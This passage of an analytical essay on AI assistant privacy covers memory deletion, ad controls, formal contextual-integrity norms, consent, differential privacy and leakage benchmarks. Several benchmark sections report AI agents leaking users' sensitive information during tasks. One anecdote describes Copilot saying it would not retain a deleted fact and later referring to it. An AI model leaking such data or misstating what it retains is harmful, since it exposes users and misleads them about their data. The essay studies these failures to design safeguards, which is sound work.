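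The links also help the company find everything that depends on a withdrawn message. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, gives the example of a user who mentions living in Paris and later deletes that message and the assistant's reply. Later replies still reveal the city, because the model had the deleted messages in view when it wrote them. Ohrimenko defines what must go as follows. For a message *m*, let *R*(*m*) be the set of replies that the model wrote with *m* in view. Then

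Dep(*m*) = {*m*} ∪ Dep(*r*₁) ∪ Dep(*r*₂) ∪ …, for every reply *r* in *R*(*m*).

The system deletes the message *m*, every reply written with *m* in view, every reply written with one of those replies in view, and so on. This removes any trace of the message, but it also deletes harmless replies. If the model always saw the whole conversation, deleting the first message would delete every reply. Ohrimenko's system deletes fewer harmless replies because it shows the model only the most relevant earlier messages.

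Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, propose a method that preserves more. The system takes everything that depends on the withdrawn item out of use, then tries to rebuild each conclusion from the remaining evidence and restores only those that pass a check. Suppose the assistant had concluded from "pregnant" that the user wants a larger flat, will take leave in spring and will soon have less money. If she withdraws "pregnant", all three conclusions go out of use. The first can return because she also asked about larger flats, but nothing else supports the other two.

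Zhao and colleagues tested six existing memory systems and found that, after a source changed, the systems left 70 to 94 per cent of the affected items in use. Their own method left none in use, which its design guarantees if the system has a complete record of which items it derived from which sources. Rebuilding was less successful, restoring 5 to 45 per cent of the items that seemed repairable. The tests used records of software tools and long tasks rather than user profiles, but they still suggest that a company should expect to lose most of what it built on a withdrawn inference.

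### The controls that assistants offer now

ChatGPT already has many controls over memory and ads. The table draws on OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* and *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, and on the advertising help page for users, all as they stood in October and November 2026.

| Control | What it does | What it does not reach |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't mention this again" | Makes ChatGPT refer to something less often | The chat or file it came from |
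| Correcting the memory summary | Changes what ChatGPT remembers | Details that the summary omits |
| Deleting a saved memory | Stops its use for personalization; logs may last 30 days | Mentions in past chats |
| Deleting a chat | Removes it from OpenAI's systems within 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal duties and de-identified data | Saved memories and files |
| Deleting ads data | Clears ad history and topics, within 30 days | Chats and memories |
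| Turning off ad personalization | Stops the use of other chats, ad history and topics | The current chat |
| Temporary chat | Creates no memories and shows no ads | A safety copy, for up to 30 days |

ChatGPT keeps chats on personal accounts indefinitely unless the user deletes them. None of these controls lets her reject an inference before ChatGPT uses it, and OpenAI does not say that any of them stops the system from inferring the same thing again. A "Sources" list under some answers partly meets Monteiro and colleagues' call for evidence links, though OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor.

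A user who wants to remove one fact has to look for it in the memory summary, saved memories, chats, files and connected apps. OpenAI's list of these places does not include ad topics, so she may have to correct the same mistake in two systems. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls* (2026), the settings page said when ads began in February that it would save interests as users interacted with ads and gave feedback. A user who clicked a pram ad for her sister could have had prams saved as her own interest without saying anything about herself. OpenAI keeps such clicks out of ChatGPT's memory, so this mistake would not affect ChatGPT's answers to her.

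Consent to personalized ads leaves a similar gap. KIberblick's *ChatGPT-Werbung* (2026) reports that OpenAI's European policy requires consent for ads based on past chats, but not for generic ads based on the current chat. The user's choice therefore controls how much of her history the system can use, but doesn't limit what it may infer from the current chat.

According to Dash, OpenAI also has a policy that ChatGPT should not remember sensitive information, such as health information, unless the user asks it to. But Dash found health information in the ChatGPT memories of 35 per cent of participants, and users had explicitly requested very few of the entries. The percentage is approximate because a language model classified the entries and agreed with human annotators 74 per cent of the time.

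Other assistants have similar gaps. Microsoft's Copilot lets users delete conversations and individual saved memories. When Ohrimenko deleted a fact from Copilot's saved memories and asked it to forget the fact, Copilot replied that it would not retain it, but later referred to it because it was still in the chat history. Google's Gemini, unlike ChatGPT, lets users delete a single prompt without deleting the whole conversation, but the deleted information still appeared in Gemini's later replies. These are individual demonstrations, so they don't establish how often deletion fails.

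### What the rules cost

Monteiro and colleagues suggest showing users each new inference with its evidence, so that they can accept or reject it before the assistant relies on it. Their tool drew an average of 411 inferences per participant. Reviewing that many at ten seconds each would take more than an hour, and many people would soon accept everything without reading it. Preferences set in advance take less effort but ignore the circumstances of each inference. Banning whole categories, such as relationships, would block many inferences that users welcome.

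The three tests for generation reduce this burden because the system can discard most candidate inferences before asking the user. It would ask only about inferences that would last, and those would expire if the user didn't answer. The system should not ask about pregnancy, because the question would reveal the inference.

Evidence links create a privacy risk of their own, since they collect the most revealing messages in one place. The system should store references to messages rather than copies, so that deleting a message also removes it from the evidence. *MemShift* (2026) reduces the record to what software needs to detect that a derived memory is out of date: how many events each source contains, which version of the definition applied, and what wrote the memory. That saves space and exposes less, but a user who asks why the system inferred that she is pregnant still needs to see her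 own words. Deletion records can also preserve what users wanted removed. *Forget the Lineage* found that a version of mem0, a widely known memory tool, copies the text of each deleted memory into a history table. A log should record that a deletion happened without repeating the deleted text.

Strict rules also make an assistant less helpful. A pregnant user who has not asked it to remember her pregnancy may have to mention it whenever she asks about food or medicines, and forgetting could be dangerous. The assistant can reduce this risk by including pregnancy warnings wherever they are relevant. Monteiro and colleagues argue that better controls can improve usefulness as well as privacy, because many inferences people disliked would also have led to worse answers. This is convincing for mistakes and for passing interests treated as permanent, but some accurate inferences are both uncomfortable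 and useful. One participant would put up with being "a little creeped out" if the assistant saved time. People like that, and disabled users who are tired of explaining themselves, should be able to have a fact stored by asking in a single sentence.

### Draft rules for the pregnancy example

The numbers in these rules are choices that a company would have to defend.

**Generation**

1. The assistant may consider that the user could be pregnant only while answering a question whose answer depends on it.
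2. The system may not turn task material into a claim about the user, and it treats doubtful messages as task material.
3. The system may not store an inferred pregnancy. It may store a pregnancy that the user states as her own and asks it to remember.
4. Any other lasting inference needs self-descriptions from two conversations, at least one of which identifies the user as the subject. It must also serve a request she has made.
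5. A separate system may classify a chat as sensitive or an account as a minor's in order to block ads. It passes on only "no ads".

**Retention**

6. A suspicion of pregnancy expires when the conversation ends, or after 24 hours without a message if she leaves the chat open.
7. A pregnancy that the user asked the assistant to remember expires on the due date she gave, or after nine months. The system does not replace it with "has a baby", because she may have lost the pregnancy.
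8. The system links every stored inference to its source messages. If the user rejects an inference or deletes its source, the system withdraws everything derived from it, including ad topics, and restores only what other evidence supports.
9. The user does not have to give a reason for rejecting an inference, and the system does not keep the rejected text.
10. The assistant may retrieve old health messages only to answer a new question about health.

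Under these rules, the assistant treats the user the same way whether she is pregnant or asking for her sister. It tells her how much folic acid doctors recommend for pregnant women and for others, and it searches for flats by size. It keeps no label that she might need to correct or want to hide. However, her questions stay in the chat history until she deletes them, and only rule 10 stops the assistant from combining them again.

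## Setting rules for passing inferences on

The retention rules stop the system from storing an inferred pregnancy, but the assistant may still make that inference while it answers the question about folic acid. If the user then asks it to arrange viewings of larger flats, it will still have the inference available when it writes to a booking service. An instruction to share inferences "only where appropriate" would not determine what it may write, because no program can check a message for appropriateness.

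*Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010) translates large parts of two American privacy laws, one for banks and one for healthcare, into logic. It leaves out a clause that calls for "appropriate standards" to protect customer records, because the clause doesn't specify what anyone must do. The translated clauses specify who may send what to whom, and what must happen before or afterwards. An assistant's rules for passing on inferences need to specify the same things.

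### Permitting and forbidding norms

DeYoung and colleagues built on a logic that Nissenbaum had helped to create. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) expresses informational norms as formulas that a computer can check against a record of messages. Permitting norms allow a sender to pass on information if a condition holds, and forbidding norms prohibit it unless a condition holds.

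Here is a permitting norm for the flat viewings:

inrole(*p*₁, assistant) ∧ inrole(*p*₂, booking service) ∧ inrole(*q*, user) ∧ (*t* ∈ housing needs) ∧ earlier(request(*q*, *p*₂))

The sender is *p*₁, the recipient is *p*₂, the subject is *q*, and *t* is the type of information. The expression inrole(*x*, *r*) is true if *x* is acting in role *r*. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∈ means "is a kind of". The last part, the transmission principle, is true if the user has already asked the assistant to contact this service. The rule allows the assistant to tell a booking service what sort of flat a user needs if she has asked it to use that service.

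A forbidding norm for pregnancy could be:

inrole(*p*₁, assistant) ∧ inrole(*p*₂, outside company) ∧ (*t* ∈ pregnancy) ⊃ earlier(approve(*q*, *p*₂, *t*))

The symbol ⊃ means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true". So the assistant may tell an outside company that someone is pregnant only if that person has approved it. The norm doesn't restrict a message about bedrooms, because such a message makes the left side false. Since *q* doesn't have to be a user, the norm also protects the user's sister.

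The logic combines the norms in one formula, which must hold for every piece of information in a message *m*:

send(*p*₁, *p*₂, *m*) ⊃ (*P*₁ ∨ *P*₂ ∨ …) ∧ (*F*₁ ∧ *F*₂ ∧ …)

Here the *P*s are the permitting norms, the *F*s are the forbidding norms, and ∨ means "or". The assistant may send the message only if at least one permitting norm and all the forbidding norms are true. So if the user agreed to tell the booking service about her pregnancy, her approval would satisfy the forbidding norm, but the company would still need a norm that permits the assistant to send that kind of information.

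Under this formula, a program blocks any flow that no norm covers, which fits the principle that a disputed flow stays forbidden until the company justifies it. But the program should record why it blocked each message. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* distinguishes a breach, where a flow departs from a norm, from a lacuna, where no norm applies. Both need evaluation, but a lacuna may only mean that nobody has written the norm yet.

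The program also needs a record of past requests and approvals. *The VACCINE Framework for Building DLP Systems* (2017), which describes rules for software that prevents data leaks, stores such permissions explicitly. Its designers also list important flows that the rules must allow and flows that they must block, then check the draft rules against both lists. For the assistant, a search for three bedrooms belongs on the first list and telling a letting agent about a baby belongs on the second.

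A company could instead train the model to judge each message. In *Context Reasoner*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to decide whether cases complied with the GDPR, the EU's AI Act and HIPAA, the American health privacy law. It was right 88 per cent of the time on average, up from 80 per cent before training, which is useful for reviewing cases but still leaves about one in eight wrong. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) objects to this kind of training because "the model still makes the decision". For a rule about pregnancy, having a separate program check every outgoing message is safer.

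Shvartzshnaider and Duddu criticize rule-based systems for leaving out the values and goals that norms serve. An engineer who sees only a formal rule can't tell whether an unforeseen case should be an exception, so the specification should state the reason for each rule.

### Facts that a recipient can work out

The assistant could reveal a pregnancy without mentioning one, for instance by asking the booking service for a flat with "room for a cot by March". The logic deals with this through computation rules, which specify that anyone who knows certain attributes of a person can work out another. In DeYoung and colleagues' example, a street, city and state together give a postal code, so a message that contains all three also counts as containing the postal code, and any norm about postal codes applies to it.

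The company could write a similar rule that a user who asks about nausea, folic acid and larger flats is pregnant. But that is true of only some people who ask these questions, whereas an address determines the postal code for everyone. DeYoung and colleagues left rules that don't hold for everyone to future work because it was unclear how to enforce them.

The company can still adopt the rule for norms that forbid a flow of information. The program will then treat the questions as containing a pregnancy whether the user is pregnant or asking for her sister, so the norm will protect her either way. But the program will block too much, because a long enough shopping list hints at almost any attribute. Nissenbaum also rejects the idea that a store should guard every record of vitamins as it would a record of pregnancy. The company should therefore list only the combinations that make a sensitive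 attribute fairly likely, and choose that threshold the same way it chooses its other accuracy thresholds.

A recipient may also be able to infer an attribute by combining separate messages. Suppose the assistant orders folic acid from a pharmacy's service on Monday and a remedy for morning nausea on Thursday. Under the computation rule, neither order contains the attribute "pregnancy", but the pharmacy can infer it from the two together. The logic keeps a record of what each party knows and updates it after every message, so the norm could refer to what the pharmacy would know after Thursday's order. In practice, the company can account only for what it has sent the pharmacy, because it can't see the pharmacy's other records.

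The logic also doesn't specify how to identify the attributes in a message. DeYoung and colleagues assume an "oracle", a function that takes raw text and lists every attribute in it, but they don't define it because classifying text is so complex. An assistant company would probably use a language model for this. Even with an exact rule, the outcome would then depend on whether the model classifies "room for a cot" as revealing a pregnancy.

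### Why purpose has to be added

If OpenAI's ad system reads the question about folic acid and picks an ad for prams, the information stays within the company, so the formula above doesn't apply. A company could fully obey a rule against telling advertisers about pregnancies and still use inferred pregnancies to target the ads it sells.

The 2006 logic did not include purposes. DeYoung and colleagues had to add them to translate a HIPAA clause that lets healthcare organizations use or disclose health information for their own treatment, payment or operations. They attached a purpose *u* to each message and arranged the purposes in a hierarchy, so that giving a blood test counts as a kind of treatment. *GoldCoin* (2024) includes a norm of this type that lets a doctor send a patient's blood test results to another doctor if the purpose falls under treatment planning.

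If a company's hierarchy lists choosing ads as a kind of "improving the service", any permission to improve the service will cover ads. The specification should give advertising its own branch.

Even with purposes attached, the formula of DeYoung and colleagues mainly checks messages, so it would still miss an ad system that only reads the company's own data. Datta's proposed sixth parameter, use, would cover this case. Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that she was "increasingly persuaded" of the need for it, citing company takeovers. If one company is barred from sending data to another, the second can still get the data by buying the first. If a pram retailer bought the company that runs the assistant, a norm about recipients would no longer forbid much, but a norm against using health questions to sell prams would still apply.

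In *CA-CI*, the proposal based on human capabilities discussed earlier, Roemmich, Martin and Schaub (2026) add purpose as an explicit parameter because the transmission principle only implies it. They give the example of Foodinho, a delivery company whose customers rate their deliveries. Customers expect the company to use the ratings to evaluate its service. If it uses them to evaluate individual workers, the sender, recipient and information type stay the same, but the ratings now affect someone's job. However, Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's glossary mentions purposes in its account of norms but does not list purpose among its five parameters, and the formal definition that Hu and colleagues use does not include purpose.

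Datta (2018), in *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, describes Legalease, a language for writing rules about use, which Microsoft adopted for its search engine Bing. One of its rules denies the use of full IP addresses for advertising but allows shortened ones. A rule for the assistant could take the same form:

DENY DataType PregnancySignal UseForPurpose Advertising
EXCEPT ALLOW UseForPurpose WithholdingAds

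The exception is for the protective systems that keep ads away from health questions.

Purpose is harder to check than the other parts of a norm. Datta calls roles, data types and the order of events "black-and-white" concepts, and purposes and beliefs "grey" ones. A log can show which program read a message, but not what the engineers intended. The specification can avoid much of this difficulty by defining purpose according to which program reads the data. Anything the ad selector reads then counts as used for advertising, whatever the company intended.

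That leaves systems that never produce a pregnancy label. Datta discusses a classifier that receives records of purchases of scent-free lotion and prenatal vitamins and decides who gets coupons for diapers. It makes "proxy use" of pregnancy if the purchases strongly predict pregnancy and affect who gets the coupons. Both conditions are necessary because a system could ignore the purchases it receives, or base its decisions on purchases unrelated to pregnancy.

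This definition covers an ad system that only compares lists of numbers. Engineers can remove the folic acid question from the input and check whether the pram ad still appears. But the definition also covers the question "which pram should I buy?", because it strongly predicts pregnancy and changes the user's ads. The rule needs an exception for ads that match a product the user has asked about buying, since those ads would make sense even if the system could infer nothing else about her.

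### A decision table for four inferences

The table applies these distinctions to four inferences and four uses. Each cell gives a verdict with its condition, then a reason. "Disputed" marks cells where reasonable people with the same facts could reach a different verdict. A click on an ad counts as disclosure to the advertiser if the ad's audience reveals the attribute.

| Inference | Better answers | The platform's ad selection | Disclosure to an advertiser | Action by a third-party tool |
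|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in running | Allow if it rests on what she said about herself. A mistake costs her little. | Allow if she has turned on ad personalization. Shops commonly do this. | Disputed. Allow if she approves the advertiser and the purpose. Most people would not mind, but an insurer could exploit it. | Allow if the task needs it, such as entering a race. She asked for the task. |
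| Income bracket | Allow for the current question if she gave no budget. Prices affect the answer. | Disputed. Forbid until the company shows that it does no harm. Such ads can exploit debt. | Forbid in all cases. A seller could charge her more. | Allow only a price limit that she approves. The tool does not need her income. |
| Pregnancy | Allow only while answering a question that depends on it. A missing warning could harm her. | Disputed. Forbid, except for ads that match a product she asked to buy. She may have told nobody. | Forbid in all cases. She can tell a seller herself. | Allow only in words that she approves. The recipient may know her family or employer. |
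| Marital conflict | Disputed. Allow only in the conversation where she raised it. It may help, but it also concerns her husband. | Forbid in all cases. An ad could exploit her distress or alert her husband. | Forbid in all cases. Her husband has not agreed either. | Allow only in words that she approves, such as a request for a counsellor. She chose to seek help. |

The verdicts are stricter for sharing outside the platform, in line with the comfort ratings Monteiro and colleagues collected. Unlike those ratings, the table allows more sharing with tools than with advertisers, because a tool acts on the user's request and the user can inspect what it receives.

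Income is the hardest of the disputed cells. Someone could reasonably allow it, because shops have long advertised differently in rich and poor districts, and a person short of money may welcome an ad for a discount. But advertisers could also use the inference to target her with expensive loans or keep ads for well-paid jobs away from her. Many of these ads would also reach the wrong people, since models infer income poorly from chats. A company could partly satisfy both sides by letting users enter a price range for ads.

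A reader who values continuity would let the assistant remember a marital quarrel, so that it doesn't suggest a romantic weekend a week later. But there is reason to prefer the narrower rule, because users are less comfortable with inferences about relationships and a file on the marriage would leave out the husband's side of the story.

No survey has settled whether an AI assistant that infers a pregnancy should follow the norms for a doctor or those for a shop assistant. When the assistant infers that someone runs, the question is whether a small risk to a few people justifies asking every user for permission to share that inference.

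### Consent and approval

Many cells in the table depend on the user's agreement. Nissenbaum notes that consent can be necessary for a flow, sufficient for it, or both. If consent is sufficient, it belongs in a permitting norm, and the company may send the information once the user agrees. Consent that is only necessary belongs in a forbidding norm, and the flow still needs a separate justification. Companies usually treat consent as sufficient, but for sensitive inferences the specification should treat it as only necessary.

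One-off consent, such as accepting the terms when opening an account, is the weakest form of consent. Nissenbaum's objection that no notice can be both readable and complete is even stronger for inferences, because the company can't describe a conclusion it hasn't drawn yet. A woman who accepted the terms two years before she became pregnant did not consider whether an advertiser should learn of her pregnancy.

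The formula earlier(approve(…)) has the same fault, because it stays true forever once she has agreed. DeYoung and colleagues' logic includes an operator, *S* for "since", that corrects this:

¬withdraw(*q*) *S* approve(*q*, *p*₂, *t*, *u*)

The symbol ¬ means "not". The formula is true if she approved this recipient, information and purpose at some point and has not withdrawn her approval since. DeYoung and colleagues also added clock time to the logic, because banking law requires some notices at least once a year. The company can use clock time to make an approval lapse, perhaps after a year for an interest in running and on the due date for a pregnancy.

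Approval for each recipient and purpose, which Monteiro and colleagues recommend for secondary use, is much more informative because the user knows who will learn what and why. It works well for the few outside services that a person uses regularly, but not for advertising. Buchodi's investigation covered pixels from 936 advertisers. Asking a user about four inferences for each would take 3,744 questions, or more than five hours at five seconds per question. Hardly anyone would read them all, so the result would be much like one-off consent. It is more honest to forbid sharing inferences with advertisers by default and let users who want to share them name an advertiser.

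This kind of approval must also restrict what the recipient does next. Under US banking law, an outside company that gets customer data from a bank generally can't pass it to another outside company unless the bank could lawfully have shared it with that company directly. Similarly, the booking service should be allowed to tell a landlord only what the assistant could have told the landlord. The assistant's company can't see those later messages, so it has to impose this rule by contract.

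Asking the user to approve each action suits third-party tools best. Before the assistant contacts the booking service, it shows the user the exact message it will send. If the draft asks for a flat "for a couple expecting a baby" because she had asked about folic acid for her sister, she can delete the phrase before the message is sent. Neither one-off consent nor approval of the booking service would have let her catch the mistake.

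Frequent requests for approval train people to click "yes", and an assistant that arranges a move might contact twenty services. The company could ask only when a message contains something the user did not supply for that task. The assistant should also leave sensitive guesses out of its drafts, because a draft that mentions a baby reveals the inference to anyone looking at the user's screen. The user may approve a message without realizing what the recipient could work out from it, so the computation rules should still apply to approved messages.

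None of these approvals works if the wrong person gives it. In the forbidding norm, *q* is the person the information is about, so if the assistant correctly infers that the user's sister is pregnant, the user's click does not satisfy the norm. A strict program would stop the user from booking a midwife for her sister, even at her sister's request. The company could accept the user's word when she types the fact herself for that booking, but it should not accept it for anything the assistant inferred.

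### Totals and differential privacy

Companies often avoid asking for approval by giving advertisers only totals. But comparing two totals can expose one person, even when the group is large.

Suppose an assistant company told retailers how many people on an uploaded customer list its system had matched to baby products. (OpenAI's reports don't include this figure.) A retailer uploads a list of 30,000 customers and gets a total of 412. It then uploads the same list without one woman and gets 411. If nothing else has changed, the retailer knows the system matched her. Each total is harmless by itself, and a minimum list size of 25,000 would not have stopped the retailer from learning this.

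Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the totals. Benthall and Cummings (2024), in *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, give the standard definition. Let *X* and *X*′ be two databases that differ in one person's entry, and let *M* be the method that produces the report. The method is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

Pr[*M*(*X*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*X*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

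Pr stands for probability, *e* is about 2.718, and *δ* is usually zero or extremely small. The important number is *ε* (epsilon). If it is close to zero, any given report is almost equally likely whatever one person's entry contains, so the report reveals almost nothing about her.

The next table shows what *ε* means for the woman on the list. It assumes that *δ* is zero and that the retailer initially put the chance that the system had matched her at 5 per cent. The last column gives the highest estimate of that chance that the retailer could justify after seeing a report that includes her, even if it knew everyone else's entry. The noise follows the Laplace distribution, a common choice, and its average size for a simple count is 1/*ε*.

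| *ε* | Average error in the total | Highest justified estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 people | 5.5% |
| 1 | 1 person | 12.5% |
| 8 | About 0.1 people | 99.4% |

With *ε* at 0.1, the report might give 405 or 423 instead of 412, a difference that would hardly matter to a retailer planning its stock. If the true total were 8, the same noise would make the report useless. Strong protection therefore makes reports on small groups much less useful but has little effect on those about large groups. With *ε* at 8, the definition guarantees almost nothing in this example. Yet Benthall and Cummings report that practitioners prefer values from 1 to 8, while early theoretical work suggested 0.1 or 0.01. Saying that a report "uses differential privacy" is uninformative without the value of *ε*.

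Repeated reports weaken the protection because a retailer can average out the noise added to each one, and the values of *ε* add up. If a report with *ε* at 0.1 were updated every 15 minutes, as ChatGPT's counts of views and clicks are, a day's 96 reports would have a combined *ε* of 9.6, which is weaker protection than the bottom row of the table. The specification should therefore limit the total *ε* for a whole campaign and divide it among the reports.

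Contextual integrity and differential privacy each lack something the other has. Benthall and Cummings point out that contextual integrity was designed for complete facts about one person, not statistics about many people, while the mathematics of differential privacy does not determine how to choose *ε*. They propose adding to informational norms a "transmission property" that describes what an algorithm does to the information during transmission. A norm could then allow the company to send advertisers totals about baby products, with a combined *ε* of at most 0.1 per campaign.

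The context should determine *ε*, so it is reasonable to set a smaller *ε* for pregnancy than for running, because exposing a pregnancy does more harm. But Benthall and Cummings concede that society has no settled expectations about differential privacy, partly because many people don't understand how it works. Contextual integrity can therefore justify a stricter limit for pregnancy than for running, but not a specific value for either.

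Differential privacy also protects less than its name suggests. CPS-VO's *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* (2022), a report on a research project, warns that misconceptions about differential privacy may help to legitimize invasive systems. The technique limits what published data reveal about one person's entry, but it is designed to preserve facts about groups. In the earlier example of the pram ad, 60 per cent of the people who clicked were pregnant. Noisy totals from a large campaign would still give the seller a figure close to 60 per cent, and the seller could apply it to the next woman who clicked and gave her name. Noise in the totals does not change what her click discloses, so to protect her the company has to limit how strongly an ad's audience may correlate with pregnancy.

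## Testing whether the assistant follows the rules

Every rule in the specification needs testing, including the limit on how strongly an ad's audience may correlate with pregnancy, which works only if someone measures the correlation. The language model and the ad system need different tests, because the model could pass all of its own while the ad system used inferred pregnancies to target ads for prams. The model writes answers to users and messages to third-party tools, so testers can read its output to check whether it withheld what it should. Testers outside the company can't see how the ad system chooses ads, so they can only compare the ads that different users get.

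### How benchmarks test a model

A contextual integrity benchmark gives a model facts about an invented person and a task, such as writing to that person's landlord. An answer key specifies which facts the message needs and which it should leave out. Another model, the judge, records which facts the message reveals. Benchmarks usually report one score for leakage and another for usefulness, since a model that wrote nothing would leak nothing. An early example is CI-Bench (2024), which *PrivacyAlign* (2026) describes as 44,000 synthetic dialogues and emails across eight domains.

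Many early benchmarks gave the model only one secret to keep and one fact to share. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test for assistants with memory. Its ten invented users have an average of 147 attributes each, and the benchmark pairs each user with about 46 tasks, such as applying for a bank loan. Sharing an attribute can be necessary for one task and inappropriate for another.

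Labeling every combination of attribute and task by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers used GPT-5 to produce the reference labels. It judged each combination ten times in each of three roles from Alan Westin's privacy surveys: a "fundamentalist" who distrusts organizations that ask for information, a "pragmatist" who weighs the benefits, and someone "unconcerned". The researchers kept a label only if all the judgments agreed. On average, this left 7 attributes to share and 84 to withhold for each task, with more than a third of the attributes unlabeled.

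The completeness score is the average share of necessary attributes that the model includes. The violation score is the share of attributes that the model wrongly reveals at least once across all tasks, with five attempts at each. This measure is strict because rare mistakes add up. If a model reveals a fact with probability *p* in each message, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* messages is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, so a 2 per cent chance per message becomes 64 per cent over 50 messages.

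| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

With one attempt per task, GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1 per cent after one task to 9.6 per cent after 40. Models often chose the right subject but included too much detail. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 82 per cent of the necessary financial facts and 14 per cent of the financial facts it should have withheld. Some failures were worse, such as a message to a landlord that mentioned the user's suspended nursing licence. Instructing GPT-5 to be more careful reduced violations, but the model also left out more of the information the task needed.

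*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) avoided CIMemories for its main experiments because many of its memories make sense only alongside others and much of the released data has no labels. Some of the missing labels may be for combinations on which GPT-5's judgments differed.

### Information flow cards

Models leak much less when they fill in forms. *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025 as *Privacy Awareness for Information-Sharing Assistants*) tested assistants on 126 invented web forms, which they completed for invented people. Eight people judged which of 51 kinds of information each type of form needed. The researchers counted an item as necessary only if no rater disagreed, and let existing law override the raters. About a quarter of the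 combinations of form type and information remained unsettled, and the right response in those cases was to ask the user.

The simplest assistant decided on its own which fields to leave blank. The others had a supervisor, a separate model call that decided whether the assistant should fill in each field. In the most elaborate version, the supervisor first wrote an "information flow card" listing the flow's five parameters, along with its context and purpose, and then judged whether the flow was appropriate.

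With Google's Gemini Ultra, the self-censoring assistant filled in 21 per cent of the fields it should have left blank. A supervisor that answered only yes or no reduced this to 3 per cent, and the cards reduced it to 1 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from separating the decision from the writing. The cards mattered more for a small Mistral model, where leaks fell from 38 per cent with the yes-or-no supervisor to 6 per cent with the cards. On Gemini Ultra, the assistant with cards also filled in 86 per cent of the necessary fields correctly, compared with 79 per cent for the self-censoring one.

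Each field on a form calls for one piece of information, but an assistant writing a letter can include anything it remembers. A company therefore shouldn't treat a good score on filling in forms as evidence that the assistant will follow the rules when it writes letters.

### Scores for 2026 models

Newer models still leak information when they work as agents. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents, each a combination of a model and the software that runs it, on 936 tasks involving applications such as email, calendars and documents. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. Running each task five times raised the rates by 4 to 19 percentage points. In one case, a personnel officer asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra to send an update on a job candidate,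 and the agent told the hiring manager about a sensitive background check.

These rates probably overstate leaks in ordinary use, because the researchers worded the tasks to elicit leaks. They never requested protected information, but they might request a "self-contained" briefing, which encourages an agent to include whatever is nearby. The rates also count tasks rather than attributes, so they don't show whether models have improved since CIMemories.

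In the study, agents leaked credit card details in 17 per cent of cases, booking details in 77 per cent and personal preferences in 85 per cent. Testing only for card numbers would therefore miss most of what a booking service might learn. The same model's leak rate could also differ by more than ten percentage points depending on the software around it, so a company has to test the finished product.

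Training can reduce violations. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a new training method kept a small model's violations on CIMemories below 5 per cent after 48 tasks, compared with about 26 per cent for the original model. But later training can undo such gains. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned to be more helpful got worse at distinguishing necessary from inappropriate uses of memory. Such a model might mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company should therefore repeat its tests after every change to the model, even one unrelated to privacy.

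### Inferred and false attributes

These benchmarks do little to test how a model handles inferences. They give the model facts about invented users, which are true by design, so it doesn't have to infer them. The judge in CIMemories counts an attribute as revealed only if the message explicitly states its entire value. A request for a flat with "room for a cot by March" would therefore pass, although any letting agent would infer that the user is expecting a baby.

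*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 288 test cases that are closer to the pregnancy example. In each, a sensitive fact follows from several conversations together but from none of them alone. For instance, a user mentions an appointment date in one conversation and a booking code in another, and a directory entry in a third shows that the code means counselling at a particular clinic. The assistant then gets an ordinary task that doesn't require this fact, such as writing a packing list.

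The small model Qwen3.5-9B stated the complete secret in 6 to 14 per cent of cases across six memory systems, despite instructions not to volunteer private facts. The rate was 23 per cent when it had the full history. A case counted only if at least two of three answers linked the user to the service, the place and the date, so the rate of partial disclosure was higher.

But these secrets are also true, and the conversations prove them, whereas questions about nausea, folic acid and larger flats only make a pregnancy likely. None of these benchmarks tests what a model does with a plausible but wrong inference.

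A company could write such cases itself. In one, the user asks the three questions and then has the assistant contact a booking service. A second model sees only the outgoing message and estimates the chance that the user is pregnant. If its estimate is higher than its estimate for a message written without the health questions, the message has leaked the inference, even if it doesn't mention a baby. In another, the user explains that the vitamins were for her sister. Testers then check whether the assistant still treats the user as pregnant a week later, and whether it tells anyone about the sister.

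### Whether benchmarks measure contextual integrity

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu doubt that such tests measure privacy as Nissenbaum defines it. All nine works they examined, including CI-Bench, departed from the second thesis by using a substitute for social norms. Some used laws, but photographing a stranger on a train can be legal and still violate their privacy. Others used the preferences of survey respondents or a few raters. None assessed whether the norms were legitimate, as the fourth thesis requires.

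The objection applies more strongly to CIMemories, which was not among the nine. One model playing three roles is a weaker guide to a society's norms than eight people are. The researchers also scored GPT-5 against labels that GPT-5 had written, which may have favoured it.

Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, call contextual integrity "A Distant Ideal". They argue that software based on the theory tends to fix norms in advance and then can't adapt when the social setting changes. They recommend evaluating privacy tools in particular contexts and, where possible, deploying separate assistants for uses whose privacy needs differ widely. Their main concern is users who want to hide their prompts from an AI company, but the advice about evaluation also applies to a company testing its own assistant, which would learn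 little about how the assistant handles a pregnancy from an average over loans, leases and hospital visits.

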